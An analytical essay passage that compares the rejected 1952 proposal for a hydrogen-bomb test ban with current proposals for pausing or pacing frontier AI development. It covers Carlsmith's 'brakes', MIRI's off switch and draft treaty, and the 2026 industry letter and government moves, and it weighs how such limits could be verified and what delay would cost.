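McGeorge Bundy, who was secretary of the 1952 panel and later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Truman's government should at least have tried for a test ban. Such a ban looked unusually easy to verify, because no country could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and an explosion equivalent to several million tons of TNT would be impossible to hide. American aircraft had already collected fallout from the Soviet test of 1949. A ban would therefore not need inspectors on Soviet soil, and the demand for them had helped make earlier talks on atomic weapons fail.

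The size of an explosion would not have shown whether a test broke a ban on thermonuclear tests, because the Soviet bomb of 1953 was less powerful than a pure fission bomb that the United States had tested two weeks after Mike. Scientists would have had to analyze the debris to tell. A test ban would also have let both countries keep designing the weapon in secret, ready to test it if the agreement collapsed.

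The stronger objection is that Stalin would have refused. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Barton Bernstein's *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), a study of the 1952 proposal, shows that it had little support in Washington at a time when the country was at war in Korea and few politicians wanted to look soft.

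However, Stalin died four months after the Mike test, so postponing it by a year would have put the question to new Soviet leaders, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

Asking would probably have done little harm. The weapons physicist Herbert York estimated in *The Advisors* (1976) that if the United States had waited until the Soviet test of 1953 and then hurried, it would have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union. In the meantime it had hundreds of atomic bombs, far more than its rival. Coming second would have been tolerable, so this is a poor example of a winner-take-all race. Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb, not how much it would matter if they built it first, though in fairness to him, nobody in 1950 knew how far along they were.

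### Building the ability to stop

The 1952 panel could propose a pause because governments already had a way to detect a test. Governments have no comparable way to detect dangerous AI development, and several recent proposals are to build one before anyone decides whether to stop. That would create what investment theorists call a real option, in this case the ability to stop later without committing to it now.

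Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI if evidence shows that safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". Within a country, a neutral body would certify each new stage of development before a company could proceed. The United States and China would limit the computing power that developers use and would check on each other. Safety research would continue, and developers could move to the next stage once they met the standard.

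The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a similar idea, an "off switch", in the *Summary* of its paper on AI governance. MIRI thinks the current path will probably lead to human extinction and wants a long worldwide halt, but it argues that countries can start building the legal and technical means of stopping without first agreeing that they should stop. It rejects three alternatives: an American national project to win the race, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It thinks the first two do too little to prevent a loss of control, and that sabotage could lead to war.

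MIRI's researchers have also drafted a treaty that would halt development at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China:

- Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took to train.
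- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Owners must keep any cluster larger than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the checks, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

The halt would last until, for example, safety researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed on their methods. It would have no final deadline and could last for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, so they also describe a version that starts with transparency and adds restrictions in stages.

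They don't think it is safe to build the switch and wait to use it. Limits on training come too late once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, because governments must then control every copy in use. Chips also spread, and states may build secret facilities. If they are right, waiting is an altering deferral, because the option to stop gets weaker each year it goes unused.

Many people inside the leading AI companies now want the means to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter says the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier,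 as Fortune (2026) reports, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, also reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare, not to slow down now.

The letter's vagueness made it easier for rivals to sign it together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

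On 12 September, Amodei went a little further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

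| Proposal | What it asks of the United States | What it asks of China | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | License AI at home and negotiate limits abroad | Accept matching limits | Mainly chips and data centres |
| MIRI's off switch | Help build the means to halt | The same | Chips, and some research |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Halt, give up its lead and admit inspectors | Halt and admit inspectors | Chips, training runs and researchers |
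| *Pacing the Frontier* | Support work on the tools | Nothing specific | Left for the work to settle |
| Amodei | Accept outside evaluators in its companies, then coordinate | Cooperate at the third step | At first, the companies' own work |

### What governments have done since

Governments have so far talked about AI more than they have set up ways to manage it. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue, according to Reuters. The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel could build some trust, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

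Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had already implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

The US government can already stop some AI models from being released at home. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Neither case gave China a reason to slow down or helped the United States see what Chinese developers were doing.

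### Could a country cheat?

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and look for old ones through sales records and power use. Even so, limits on AI would be harder to verify than a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, because a test can be detected from across an ocean, while inspectors need to get inside a data centre to learn what its chips are doing.

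Better algorithms are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had stopped could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI that does its own research could speed it up. A treaty might not prevent such a project, since the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

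MIRI's draft answers this with its ban on research. It suggests that governments could check the ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. That is possible in principle, but each government would have to believe what the other's scientists tell it. Carlsmith thinks that limits on chips alone could give countries reasonable confidence for a few years, and that those would be the most useful years for safety research. His claim is more modest and seems easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on anybody proving that secret research has stopped.

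Countries could also abandon the agreement openly. The draft relies on sanctions and, if those fail, on stronger measures to disrupt a project. Carlsmith mentions placing approved data centres where other countries could destroy them if the agreement broke down. Such threats might deter a country from leaving, but carrying them out could start a war. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips shortens the warning time. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose much of today's AI.

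Deciding when to resume may be as hard as stopping. To show an international body that its next system was safe, an American company might have to reveal its best methods to people who could pass them to China. Carlsmith regards this as a serious barrier, and the leading country has the most to lose from such disclosure. The United States would give up a lead that Scher and colleagues put at about six months and the AI Futures Project puts at a year, the estimate from which Gan took his deadline.

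### Who would control the brakes?

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that an organisation strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power. An aviation regulator certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, which limits its power. No neutral body has that kind of authority over the United States and China, and attempts to create one could end with a single project or country controlling the most powerful AI.

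Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong argument against racing, but it doesn't show that the treaty's powers would be safe. The treaty would let governments track researchers and inspect computers, and they could misuse those powers even if nobody came close to superintelligence. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and adding sunset clauses. Sunset clauses would also weaken the halt, so drafters would have to choose between that risk and the risk of misuse.

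Winning the race and making rules afterwards doesn't avoid the problem. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States secure a decisive lead and then offer China a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, and that China might start a preventive war before the United States secured that lead.

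### What people would lose by waiting

Delay also postpones any benefits safe superintelligence could bring. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, but it would rule out many advances.

Carlsmith accepts that the loss is real and compares it with the danger that a pause removes. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he estimates the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at about 0.1%. Another year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether people count only those alive now or future generations too. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for at least a few years.

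Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75% is much lower than the 2.5% that Bostrom used. For a wait of a few years, Carlsmith's figure seems better because it is the share of people who would die, though it would rise slowly as the same people aged. With a 50% launch risk that falls by a fifth each year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 7.3 years to nearly 13.

Carlsmith also criticises supporters of a pause who want near-certainty before it ends, because the last years of waiting may add more danger than they remove. If a secret project is catching up, each year of delay also raises the chance that somebody less careful launches first, so a country may have to resume before it meets its own standard.
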